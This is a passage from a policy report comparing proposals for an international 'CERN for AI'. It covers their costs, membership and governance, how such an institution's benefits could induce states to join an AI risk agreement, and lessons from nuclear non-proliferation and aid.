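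**Medium.** The other $125 million would pay 300 staff an average of $250,000 and leave $50 million for visits, regional partners, data and security. The compute budget is similar to what two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on research compute in a year, which Denain and Wu put at $141 million and $216 million. Both companies build their own models. However, MiniMax may have saved money in a way that a public institution could not. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to copy its abilities.

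At $3 per chip-hour, the top of Denain and Wu's range, the medium institution would cost $388 million. Even that is well under half of what CGIAR and its centres spend, so a group of governments could afford it.

The **large** option is the European plan. Its chips could repeat Grok 4's training in less than a month, even if each were no faster than an H100. But Juijn and colleagues chose this size to be competitive by 2026, and Anthropic now spends nearly as much on compute in eleven months as the whole plan would cost over three years. The founders would have to expect costs to keep rising.

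The small institution is the best place to start for spreading scientific capacity, because it pays for people and gives each of them enough compute to keep working at home. It could grow towards the medium size once its researchers regularly use up their chip-hours. Safety research on large models is a good reason to start at the medium size instead. The large institution would be an extravagant way to train scientists from poorer countries, and governments that want one should justify it on other grounds, such as independence from foreign companies.

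## Comparing the proposals for a shared AI institution, 2018 to 2026

Many people have proposed a "CERN for AI", but they mean very different institutions by it. The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used the name. Some would test other developers' models for safety, some would build models of their own, and some would mainly give European researchers more computing power.

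*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to sort such ideas, describes four possible bodies. A commission of experts would establish what scientists know about AI, as the UN's climate panel does for the climate. A governance organisation would set safety standards and check whether countries follow them. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would bring advanced AI to countries that lack it, and an "AI Safety Project" would give safety researchers access to large computers and to companies' models.

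The most expensive proposals since then don't fit this list well. Their supporters, in Europe and other fairly rich places, want their own advanced models so they don't have to depend on American or Chinese companies. Poorer countries have a much smaller role in these plans than in the ICTP or CGIAR.

### A European centre

In June 2018 a group of computer scientists launched a confederation of European AI laboratories, now called CAIRNE. They wanted a network of existing laboratories with a large central hub, which they compared to CERN. The network exists, but nobody has built the hub.

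The European Commission has since adopted the comparison with CERN. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said in February 2025 that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission has used similar language about its AI gigafactories (very large computing centres) and its programme for AI in science. That programme includes RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, a "virtual institute" that the Commission launched as a pilot in November 2025 with about €107 million. This is roughly 0.3% of what Juijn and colleagues thought a European AI centre would need for its first three years.

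Hoos and Irgens, who chair CAIRNE's board as chair and deputy, object that none of this resembles CERN. They attribute CERN's success to six features:

- a binding treaty between governments
- independence from companies, single countries and bodies such as the Commission, with public funding only
- a council that seats a scientist beside each government's delegate
- large, stable funding that outlasts governments
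- one main site
- researchers who come from all over Europe and later take what they have learned home

RAISE fails most of these tests. The Commission controls it, it has no central laboratory, and its funding comes from a research programme that ends in 2027. It could still help a biologist use AI to study proteins. But a scientist deciding whether to leave a permanent post for it would want to know how it will be funded after 2027.

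The most detailed alternative is the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* (2025), a sequel to the plan by Juijn and colleagues. Part of the proposed institution would work like ARPA, the American defence research agency that built the internet's forerunner. Programme directors would choose ambitious projects and pay outside teams at universities and companies to carry them out. The rest would employ its own researchers, because work on powerful models needs tight security and close daily contact.

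The first members would be EU and neighbouring states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries might join later in a lower tier, with less access to sensitive technology. Member governments would have the final say. Two boards of independent experts would publicly review whether the work still served the institution's mission and how the institution was scaling up and releasing its models. Companies would help fund the institution, which would also earn money from licences and from renting out computing power.

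Legally, it would be a "joint undertaking", a form that lets the EU run a research body with partners. It would fail at least two of Hoos and Irgens's tests, because it would have no treaty of its own and would take private money. But it could open much sooner, because the EU can create a joint undertaking without waiting for every national parliament. ICGEB, the genetic engineering centre, waited more than ten years for enough countries to join before its statutes took effect.

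A centre meant to compete with the leading AI companies can't wait ten years for a treaty, so a joint undertaking makes sense. For a centre that trains people and does long-term research, a treaty is probably worth the wait, and the centre could open under a temporary agreement in the meantime, as the ICTP did.

The Centre for Future Generations later urged the Commission, in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, to turn RAISE into something like this design, with a central hub independent enough to pay competitive salaries. RAISE would use the public share of the gigafactories' computing power, and could start before they opened by renting chips and using the EU's smaller "AI factories". The smaller sites would not be enough for long, because the EU caps spending on computing at €400 million for each one, which buys about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units. In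 early 2025 OpenAI and others were already building clusters with more than 100,000.

### A coalition of middle powers

A European centre would leave out countries such as South Korea, Japan and India, which have many AI researchers but also can't keep up with the leaders alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls such countries "AI bridge powers" and proposes that they build frontier models together. Its 29 authors include Hoos, who works in Aachen, and Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec. Others are at Oxford and at KAIST, the South Korean university that announced the plan in January 2026.

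Their economic argument is that training a model costs the same however many countries share it, although running it costs more as more people use it. They projected that one leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028. If ten countries split that equally, each would get the model for $660 million, plus the cost of running it for its own citizens.

The partnership would have a few main sites, fewer than it has members. Governments could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and might receive access and licensing rights in proportion to their contributions. Appointed managers would make most decisions without waiting for every government to agree. The partnership would also look for cheaper ways to improve AI, since its members could not match American spending.

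The plan depends on Europe's computing centres. Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, and valued the EU's commitments at more than €20 billion. If each chip were equal to an H100, half a million would provide about 3% of the computing power that existed worldwide in January 2026. Newer chips would raise that share because they are faster, but growth in the world total would lower it. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic alone would spend €20 billion on compute and infrastructure in about seven months.

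The talent figure is also less impressive than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues write that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This includes people who were born in France or India and have spent their careers in California. Some might go home for an inspiring project with good salaries and enough chips, but birthplace is weak evidence that someone wants to return.

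The authors considered whether these countries could simply use open-weight models. They objected that licences can forbid military use, and that the American and Chinese governments may stop companies from publishing models once they become dangerous enough. These are good reasons for a defence ministry to want its own model, but they matter less to a hospital, which can keep using a model it has already downloaded and rarely needs the newest one.

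Even a successful partnership would depend on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a more modest aim. It argues that middle powers can't match the United States or China in every part of AI and should not cut themselves off from useful partners, but need enough capacity of their own to keep a choice. This seems more realistic at late-2026 prices, because a coalition could test foreign models thoroughly and adapt open ones for a small fraction of what it would cost to try to build frontier models.

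The blueprint offers poor countries little. They could become research partners, but if access depends on contributions, a country with no money or chips could offer mainly its data, in return for a small share in the result. Developing countries came to resent a similar bargain over seeds.

### One civilian developer for the world

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wants many countries and companies to pool their resources in a single civilian effort to develop advanced AI, possibly across several sites. The main purpose would be to end the race between developers, because a company that fears losing its lead has a reason to cut short its safety tests.

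Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, expressed a similar wish at Davos in January 2026. Asked whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one, he said he thought he would. He described an international CERN where the best researchers would take the "final steps" to human-level AI together, with advice from philosophers and social scientists. He added that this needed worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards. Robert Wright's newsletter, excerpted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), pointed out that this promise was easy to make because nobody expected the other companies to agree.

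Under a plan published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that campaigns on AI risk, one facility would carry out all frontier training runs, and an international agency would inspect everyone else's computing centres. To make countries agree, the plan would allow only those that accepted verifiable rules on safe computing to import large numbers of advanced chips. The facility would share its models with other countries under the agency's supervision.

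This is the only kind of CERN for AI that would directly slow the AI race. It is also the hardest to create, because CERN's founders pooled money for machines that none of them owned yet, while the United States and China would have to give up something their companies have already built. Investors would expect compensation. The import rule would also do little to restrain a country that makes its own chips.

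A single developer would also have enormous power. If it made a serious mistake, no other laboratory would have a model advanced enough to check its work. The inspection agency would therefore need its own experts and the authority to stop a training run.

### Networks for training and access

Other proposals would leave frontier development to companies and help the rest of the world use AI. In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a network of training centres that would share expertise, computing power and data with poorer countries. It also recommended a global fund to pay for what those countries could not afford.

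In August 2025 governments acted on two of the body's other recommendations, setting up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI through the General Assembly. For the fund, they only asked the Secretary-General to suggest ways of raising voluntary contributions. In February 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking for $3 billion to start it. That sum would pay for ten years of a medium-sized institution like the one costed earlier, at $300 million a year. The ICTP's founders also found governments more willing to vote for a proposal than to fund it.

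The training network may have got further. Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time* (2026) reports that members of a Global AI Capacity Development Network held a round table in Shanghai in July 2026. The network's name is almost the same as the one the advisory body chose. But holding a round table is much less than providing data and chips to researchers in places such as Lusaka.

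In January 2024 Switzerland launched a cheaper alternative, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), with its two federal institutes of technology and partners that include a Finnish computing centre and Data Science Africa, a group of African researchers. ICAIN gives scientists time on supercomputers that the partners already own, for projects that serve the UN's development goals. It could start quickly because nobody had to build a data centre. But the owners also need their machines, so ICAIN can't grow much without new money.

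Countries could also buy computing power together to bargain for a lower price. Speakers discussed this at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, but disagreed about whether countries need machines within their borders or could rely on remote access, for instance through AI services on WhatsApp where connections are poor. The answer depends on the use, since a farmer needs only the service, while a health ministry may be unwilling to send patients' records abroad.

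### China's new organisation

The largest network by membership is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 and eight more joined soon afterwards. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, but not India, the United States or any EU member.

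SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the new organisation's 37 members have nearly half of the world's population. Their populations add up to about 3.3 billion, or 40%.

Any state may join WAICO. A Council of members makes the decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. Its first priority is to build members' ability to use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation. WAICO also plans to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to support the UN's work on AI.

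The most definite offer so far comes from the Chinese government. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, along with AI centres run jointly with regional groups such as the African Union. That averages 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, whereas the ICTP's workshops, conferences and research visits admitted about 4,800 people a year between 2013 and 2023, although some came from rich countries. A seminar place also helps a scientist much less than an ICTP associateship does.

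The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. By then WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to begin full operations.

CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) collects the views of three experts. Michael Caster, of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, fears that WAICO will spread the Chinese government's belief that each state should control information within its borders, which it could do through training courses and standards without passing a formal rule. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO may mostly relabel projects China already runs with individual countries. She also thinks WAICO could encourage better testing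 of Chinese models as their use spreads, since some are easier than Western ones to trick into giving dangerous answers.

Both worries are reasonable, but many members may have joined because nobody else was offering much. Blablová notes that American rules on foreign access to Anthropic's models have changed quickly, which makes China look like the steadier partner.

China, a leading AI power, has sponsored a shared institution, WAICO, apparently because it gains influence and customers for its companies. The founding of the ICTP in Trieste, which Britain and France opposed, had suggested that a leading AI power would not do this. A rich country that is not a leading AI power would still be a better host for an institution that wants both American and Chinese members.

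### What exists in late 2026

| Proposal | Who may join | Who pays | Compute | What poorer countries get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations' design | EU and neighbouring states, trusted partners | EU, members, companies | Its own, near the frontier | Perhaps a lower tier later | Not built |
| RAISE | Mainly European research teams | EU | EU public machines | Very little | Pilot, about €107 million |
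| Middle-power partnership | Countries with substantial AI capacity | Members, in money or in kind | Members' data centres, pooled | Access in line with what they contribute | Not built |
| One civilian developer | All leading companies and states, ideally | The same | Most of the world's frontier compute | Shared models | Not built |
| UN global fund | All UN members | Voluntary donors | Grants of computing time | Money, computing power, training | Seeking $3 billion |
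| ICAIN | Research institutions | Switzerland and partners | Partners' supercomputers | Free computing time | Small working network |
| WAICO | Any state | Unclear, probably mostly China | Unclear | Training and regional centres | 38 founding members, one known ratification |

None of these projects appears to have research staff on the scale of the ICTP, which has 161 people. RAISE mainly pays researchers employed elsewhere, and WAICO had not settled its leadership when SESEC described it. CEIAS found that little was known about WAICO's funding.

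UNESCO has also given AI centres in Slovenia and Morocco the Category 2 status that the ICTP's branches have. Like those branches, the centres depend on their hosts for funding.

Detailed plans that take the ICTP or CGIAR as their main model are hard to find. Abecassis and colleagues look to CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus, the ITER fusion reactor, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the Human Genome Project. These were mostly ways for countries with money and expertise to build something together. This may be why the proposals contain a great deal about chips and very little about who would employ an AI researcher in Ghana or Nepal between visits. None of the plans above combines ICAIN's computing time with the ICTP's associateships, though doing so would be fairly cheap.

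### Duplication and delay

Critics can fairly ask why the world needs another AI institution. A small country may have only a few officials who understand AI, and meetings of the UN dialogue, WAICO and regional bodies could take up much of their year. National research services made the same complaint about CGIAR's centres.

ICAIN and the UN panel have different members and offer different things, as supporters can point out. The UN's proposed training network and WAICO differ less, because they would teach many of the same people. A new institution should therefore begin with something the others don't provide, such as salaries for associates in their home countries, and borrow courses and computing time where it can.

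Speed is a bigger problem for the ambitious plans. Chatham House points out that CERN's largest accelerator took a decade and more than 10,000 scientists and engineers to design and build. It also gives the best reply, that a data centre can grow in stages as chips are added, whereas a half-built accelerator is useless. Political agreement may take longer than construction, as European scientists asked for a hub in 2018 and still don't have one.

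WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year, partly because its founders left many details for later. Governments will sign quickly if an agreement requires little of them. The founders of a new institution could therefore open a small training centre first and negotiate separately over expensive machines and access to dangerous models.

### Whether it would make AI more dangerous

A new AI developer near the frontier would join a race that many supporters of such an institution consider too fast. The Centre for Future Generations wants its proposed institution eventually to be able to advance the most capable AI systems. Abecassis and colleagues list stronger armed forces among the benefits of their proposed institution. Other developers might respond by working faster, and the new institution's discoveries could leak to them or help them directly.

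Both groups answer that their institutions would put reliability first. Abecassis and colleagues expect this to attract researchers who dislike the companies' secrecy, and the companies might then have to become more responsible to keep their staff. This could happen, but companies have other ways to keep people, including much higher pay. A public laboratory under pressure to justify spending billions of euros would also be tempted to release its models early.

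An important difference between the proposals is whether the new institution would replace existing developers or compete with them. Brundage's proposal would reduce the number of competing developers if the leading companies joined, while a European or middle-power laboratory would add one. The strongest reason to accept the extra risk from another competitor is independence from foreign governments. Safety is a weak reason, because a laboratory can do a great deal of safety research without trying to match the companies' newest models.

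An institution devoted only to safety could also do harm. Chatham House warns that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see new systems early and notice problems. The institution would also rely on those companies for access, which could make it reluctant to criticise them. Supporters hope it would attract people who would never work for an AI company, and produce tests and datasets that no company has enough reason to pay for. Part-time posts and visits would keep some of the benefits of both arrangements, because researchers could spend a few months at the institution without giving up their company jobs.

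### Whether an inspection agency should come first

Some people who worry about AI catastrophes think all these laboratories are a distraction. In their view, governments' lack of will to enforce limits is a much bigger problem than a lack of research. They want states to agree first on a few things that no developer may do, and then to create an agency like the IAEA to check compliance. Politicians like opening laboratories, so a CERN for AI could absorb the money and attention that a harder agreement needs.

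The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that gave it most of its inspection work. It promoted peaceful nuclear technology from the start and was helping to run the ICTP before the treaty existed. So an institution can start by sharing science and take on inspections later, although nuclear weapons spread to more countries in the meantime.

Somebody also has to develop the methods inspectors use. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that RAISE work on chips that can show where they are and report how people use them without revealing private data. Governments could use such chips to check whether other governments are keeping an agreement. A shared laboratory would be a good place to develop them, since a state is more likely to trust a method its own engineers have tested.

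The right order therefore depends on what the institution would do. Training and small-scale safety research add little danger, so they need not wait until governments have agreed on inspections. But if a shared developer of frontier models opened before anyone could inspect other developers, it would probably become one more competitor, and its members would have a new reason to resist limits on what they had paid for.

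## Using the institution as an inducement in a risk agreement

A government has reason to sign a risk agreement when S, the extra safety that its signature brings, plus its members-only benefits exceeds L, the cost of the limits. This simple sum leaves out what the government could gain by staying out. It also ignores the chance that donors will break their promises or that non-members will get some of the benefits free. With these included, the condition becomes

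S + p × x × G > L + V

- G is what the institution's services are worth to the government.
- x is the share of that value that only members can get.
- p is the share of the promised services it expects to receive.
- V is what it can have only by staying out, such as a fee from a developer that wants to escape inspection.

### Three kinds of state

Suppose an institution divides $300 million a year equally among 60 poorer members, so that each gets services worth $5 million. If x is 0.8 and p is 0.75, each government would count on $3 million of exclusive benefits. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

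| State | Safety (S) | Expected exclusive benefit (p × x × G) | Cost of limits (L) | Value of staying out (V) | Does it sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier developers or large data centres | $0.1 million | $3 million | $1 million | $1 million | Yes: 3.1 > 2 |
| Large data centres | $20 million | $3 million | $200 million | $100 million | No: 23 < 300 |
| Frontier developers | $200 billion if it can check its rival, $10 billion if not | About zero | $100 billion | $50 billion | Only if it can check its rival |

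The first state signs because it gives up so little by accepting the limits. But its finance ministry may value computing time for doctoral students much less than the students do, so $5 million of services may be worth less than $5 million to the people who decide.

To persuade the second state, the institution would need to offer exclusive benefits worth more than $280 million a year after the same discounts. Before discounts, the package would have to be worth about $467 million (280 ÷ 0.6), which is more than the institution's whole budget. A guaranteed supply of advanced chips might be worth that much to a country with large data centres, but a training programme would not.

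The third state would probably be paying for the institution, so its decision depends on its rival. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports Boudreaux's argument that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

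*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. Cooperation can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last about 19 months. A shared laboratory that made monitoring cheaper would therefore do more than fellowships to win over the leading powers.

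*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a different kind of inducement, in which the United States and China could agree in advance that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will share the gains. Each should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. But the winner would have no reason left to share, so the promise must bind both sides before either wins. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) also treats enforcing this kind of promise as a central difficulty.

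### Benefits that non-members get anyway

The ICTP accepts scientists from developing countries without asking their governments to give anything up, and CGIAR sends seed even to countries outside the plant treaty. This openness did much to make both institutions useful, but it also means a government loses little by refusing to sign an agreement.

In the example, if the institution published most of its work and x fell to 0.2, the first state's expected exclusive benefit would drop from $3 million to $0.75 million, and the state would no longer sign. It signs only if x is above about 0.51. If these numbers were right, an institution could leave almost half of its benefits open to everyone and still persuade such a state to sign.

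Several proposals for AI agreements overlook this problem. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft article under which states would work in good faith to distribute the benefits of safe AI "globally". It sets no amounts, and a country could presumably benefit without joining. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international AI project, notes that sharing the project's advances with another member would cost little or nothing. The advances would therefore be easy to offer, but also easy to leak. The proposal also lists greater global safety as a reason to join, although non-members would enjoy most of that too.

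*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) offers a sensible compromise for a safety laboratory. The laboratory would publish its safety findings for everyone, while members would own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Withholding safety findings would be self-defeating, since a careless laboratory in a non-member country could endanger the members.

Exclusion also faces a moral objection. Brundage argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that advanced AI exposes everyone to risk, so everyone deserves a share of what it produces. He wants a shared project to benefit even people outside it, but he also wants its benefits to give countries a strong reason to join. An institution can do both only if it reserves some benefits for members.

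### What nuclear sharing achieved

*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, finds that they often offer states clear benefits for joining or staying. The best-known example is Article IV of the NPT, which recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes this as part of a system of "rewards and benefits" for states that give up nuclear weapons.

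The IAEA delivers much of this help through its technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. The ICTP also contributes, reporting 10 to 12 joint events with the agency each year on subjects from medical physics to new kinds of reactor. Voluntary contributions fund part of the programme. A US official said in 2018, in remarks published by the New Paradigms Forum, that the United States had given more than $374 million in extra contributions since 2010.

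But countries could get the reward without joining the NPT. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an audit for the US Congress, lists assistance that the programme gave to countries outside the treaty between 1997 and 2007. It also lists recipients that had no comprehensive inspection agreement in force. The help therefore can't have been a strong reason to join. Nearly every country joined anyway, probably more because of security concerns and pressure from the superpowers.

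The main statistical studies measure whether peaceful nuclear assistance led to weapons, not whether it kept governments in the treaty. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists raised the likelihood.

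Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's aid programme, which earlier research had left out. They found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received IAEA aid related to the fuel cycle, the processes for making reactor fuel and handling it after use. Some of these processes can also produce material for a bomb.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about power reactors. Countries that were building or running them were not significantly more likely to pursue a bomb. His lists show 28 countries that had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued weapons. Another 5 (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) started an energy programme first and pursued weapons later:

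5 ÷ (28 + 5) ≈ 15%

Only Argentina had a reactor running before it began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever meant to build a bomb.

Miller says nuclear energy programmes restrain governments because they attract scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors, and because they depend on imports that suppliers can cut off. When he wrote, 31 countries had working programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those belonged to a group of suppliers that insists on inspections.

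The two sets of findings are compatible, because an agreement to train scientists differs from a working power industry. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for peaceful nuclear help, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. Hymans (2011) even argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often have held back weapons work in developing countries.

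Miller's point about fuel is the most useful part of this research for an AI institution. Unlike training, computing time resembles reactor fuel in this respect, provided the country can't easily buy it elsewhere.

### The case for an AI bargain

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) examine what rich countries and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or money. They argue that states could make access depend on joining a safety agreement. A country worried that the agreement's limits would hold back its AI industry would then get something in return for joining.

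They also suggest that sharing could slow a race. A country that trusts the leader's promise to share the gains may do better by accepting the offer than by spending heavily on a race it will probably lose. Some sharing also helps the giver directly, because an AI system that defends a foreign hospital's network may stop an attack before it spreads.

These are good reasons to try, but each depends on what else the country can get, whether it believes the promise, and what it does with the help.

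### Competing offers

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate sharing may be redundant if markets spread AI quickly. This objection has become stronger since they wrote, because open-weight models are now only months behind the best public ones. A ministry that wants to advise farmers would therefore gain little from members-only access to a frontier model.

Companies and governments make offers too. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, which is 200 times the $5 million a year in the example. Kenya is also a founding member of China's WAICO. Such offers belong in V only if Kenya would lose them by signing the risk agreement. Even if Kenya could sign and keep them all, they would make the institution's courses and computing time less valuable to Kenya.

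The United States offers partners a place in its AI supply chain through Pax Silica, a framework for cooperation on minerals, chips and data centres. According to *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), an opinion essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, Israel and Qatar both joined within 48 hours in January 2026. This suggests that governments will act quickly to get access to AI technology, even alongside a country they have no diplomatic relations with. It doesn't show that they would accept limits and inspections in exchange for that access.

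Chips would be the institution's strongest offer to countries with data centres, but they are scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that every chip the United States sells to competitors is one fewer for American companies and for the US programme of AI exports to partner countries. The institution would have to compete for the same chips, so its founders would need supply contracts before promising any to members.

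### Whether the promise would last

A government that signs would give something up immediately and receive the benefits over many years, so it has good reason to doubt the donors' promises. Dennis and colleagues note that only 5 of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023, decades after the UN set it. CGIAR's research programmes received about a quarter less than they expected in 2025. In the example, the first state would refuse to sign if it expected to receive less than about 48% of what the donors promised.

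The 1994 deal with North Korea shows how late delivery can weaken a bargain. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and other benefits. Construction was still at an early stage when the deal collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and the reactors were never finished. Delay was not the only cause of the collapse, since North Korea had also been secretly working on enriching uranium.

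One remedy would be to let a state's obligations lapse if the benefits stop. This would be fair, but it would also be dangerous, because a budget cut in one donor country could free dozens of others from their limits on AI. An endowment would be safer. If the founders could spend 4% of it each year, they would need $7.5 billion to provide $300 million annually:

$300 million ÷ 0.04 = $7.5 billion

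They are unlikely to raise that much at the start. A smaller fund covering two or three years of core services would at least give members time to find new donors.

### Whether sharing would add to the danger

Brown and Kaplow's result is a better guide for AI than Fuhrmann's finding about training. It links the risk to help with particular processes, and it supports restricting only the most sensitive work. Fuhrmann's finding suggests that even basic AI courses might help a government do something dangerous, but students could learn most of the methods elsewhere, as with ICGEB's fellowships, which weakens the comparison.

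A country threatened by a hostile neighbour may be the one whose signature matters most, but also the one most likely to misuse what it receives for signing. The institution might still give it training and medical AI, but should be slower to give it large amounts of unsupervised computing power.

Sharing can also speed up a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which technology from the leader narrows the gap, and a country that would have given up competes instead. The institution could reduce this risk by giving would-be competitors finished applications and supervised access, while keeping the methods for building frontier models to itself.

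Paying countries to accept limits creates another bad incentive. If only countries with data centres got the largest packages, others might invite risky developers so they could be paid to send them away. The institution should publish its scale of benefits in advance and pay nothing extra for data centres that a country builds after the negotiations begin.

### Tiered access

Under a tiered system, everyone could use models that are safe to publish, and members could also use stronger ones on the institution's computers. Brundage proposes a similar range of access, from openly published weaker models to limited remote use of the most capable system. States that accepted more of the risk agreement's terms would get more access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests reaching a full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency.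 Each stage could open another tier.

The inducement fails if the tiers are too similar. The agreement itself could cause this, because a pause would keep the members' best models at their current level while open-weight developers caught up. Unless the agreement also limited the publication of powerful models, the exclusive tier could lose most of its value within a year. Members would then need other exclusive benefits, such as computing time, engineers to adapt models, and datasets.

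Tiers can also send the wrong message to safety-conscious states. If governments that accepted inspections gained access to more dangerous models, the agreement would spread the models it was meant to control. Higher tiers should instead offer more useful work from the models without giving members direct control of them. For example, the institution's staff could carry out drug research for a member's scientists.

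### Computing time that the institution can withdraw

Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can increase, reduce or end cloud access as needed. This makes computing time a better inducement than donated chips, which a country keeps after it breaks the agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that chip-based metering and enforcement are not yet reliable enough for treaties, but the institution can close an account on its own computers without them.

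The threat is weak if the state can quickly rent similar chips from a company. Trade rules could prevent this. One plan in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would have an international body certify states that met its standards, and would require certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would stop large exports of advanced chips to states that inspectors had not found compliant. Either rule would give countries with data centres a much stronger reason to sign than fellowships could, though neither would work well against a country that makes its own chips.

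Such rules also turn an inducement into a penalty. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could block technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to unblock it in return for concessions. Access could also become coercive later, once a country's hospitals depended on it. A poorer government might reasonably fear a threat to withdraw that access over an unrelated vote.

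The charter should therefore limit suspension to breaches of the risk agreement, and an independent panel should decide whether a breach has occurred. Hospitals and other essential services should get several months to switch to another system, unless their access is itself dangerous. Individual scientists should keep a basic allowance whatever their government does, so that a suspension doesn't push them to emigrate. Members could lose the much larger national allowance, a loss that a ministry would notice sooner.

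### Seats in governance

The institution can reserve votes for members, and granting them uses no chips. Brundage thinks some countries would join a project they didn't consider ideal in order to influence it. A say in the safety rules may matter more than a few hundred fellowships to a country that can't build frontier AI but will live with its effects.

The vote's value depends on the decisions it affects. If the leading developers stay outside, or their governments can veto anything important, members would be voting on little more than which courses to offer. Votes with real power could also be misused. Brundage warns that a country with a secret AI project could use its votes to slow the shared project while its own catches up.

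The founders could give members a real vote on matters the institution controls, such as who gets computing time, what it publishes and when it suspends a state. They could also give poorer members some seats on the panel that reviews inspection results. Those members would then learn what the leading powers' laboratories are doing, which neither a company nor an open-weight model could offer them.
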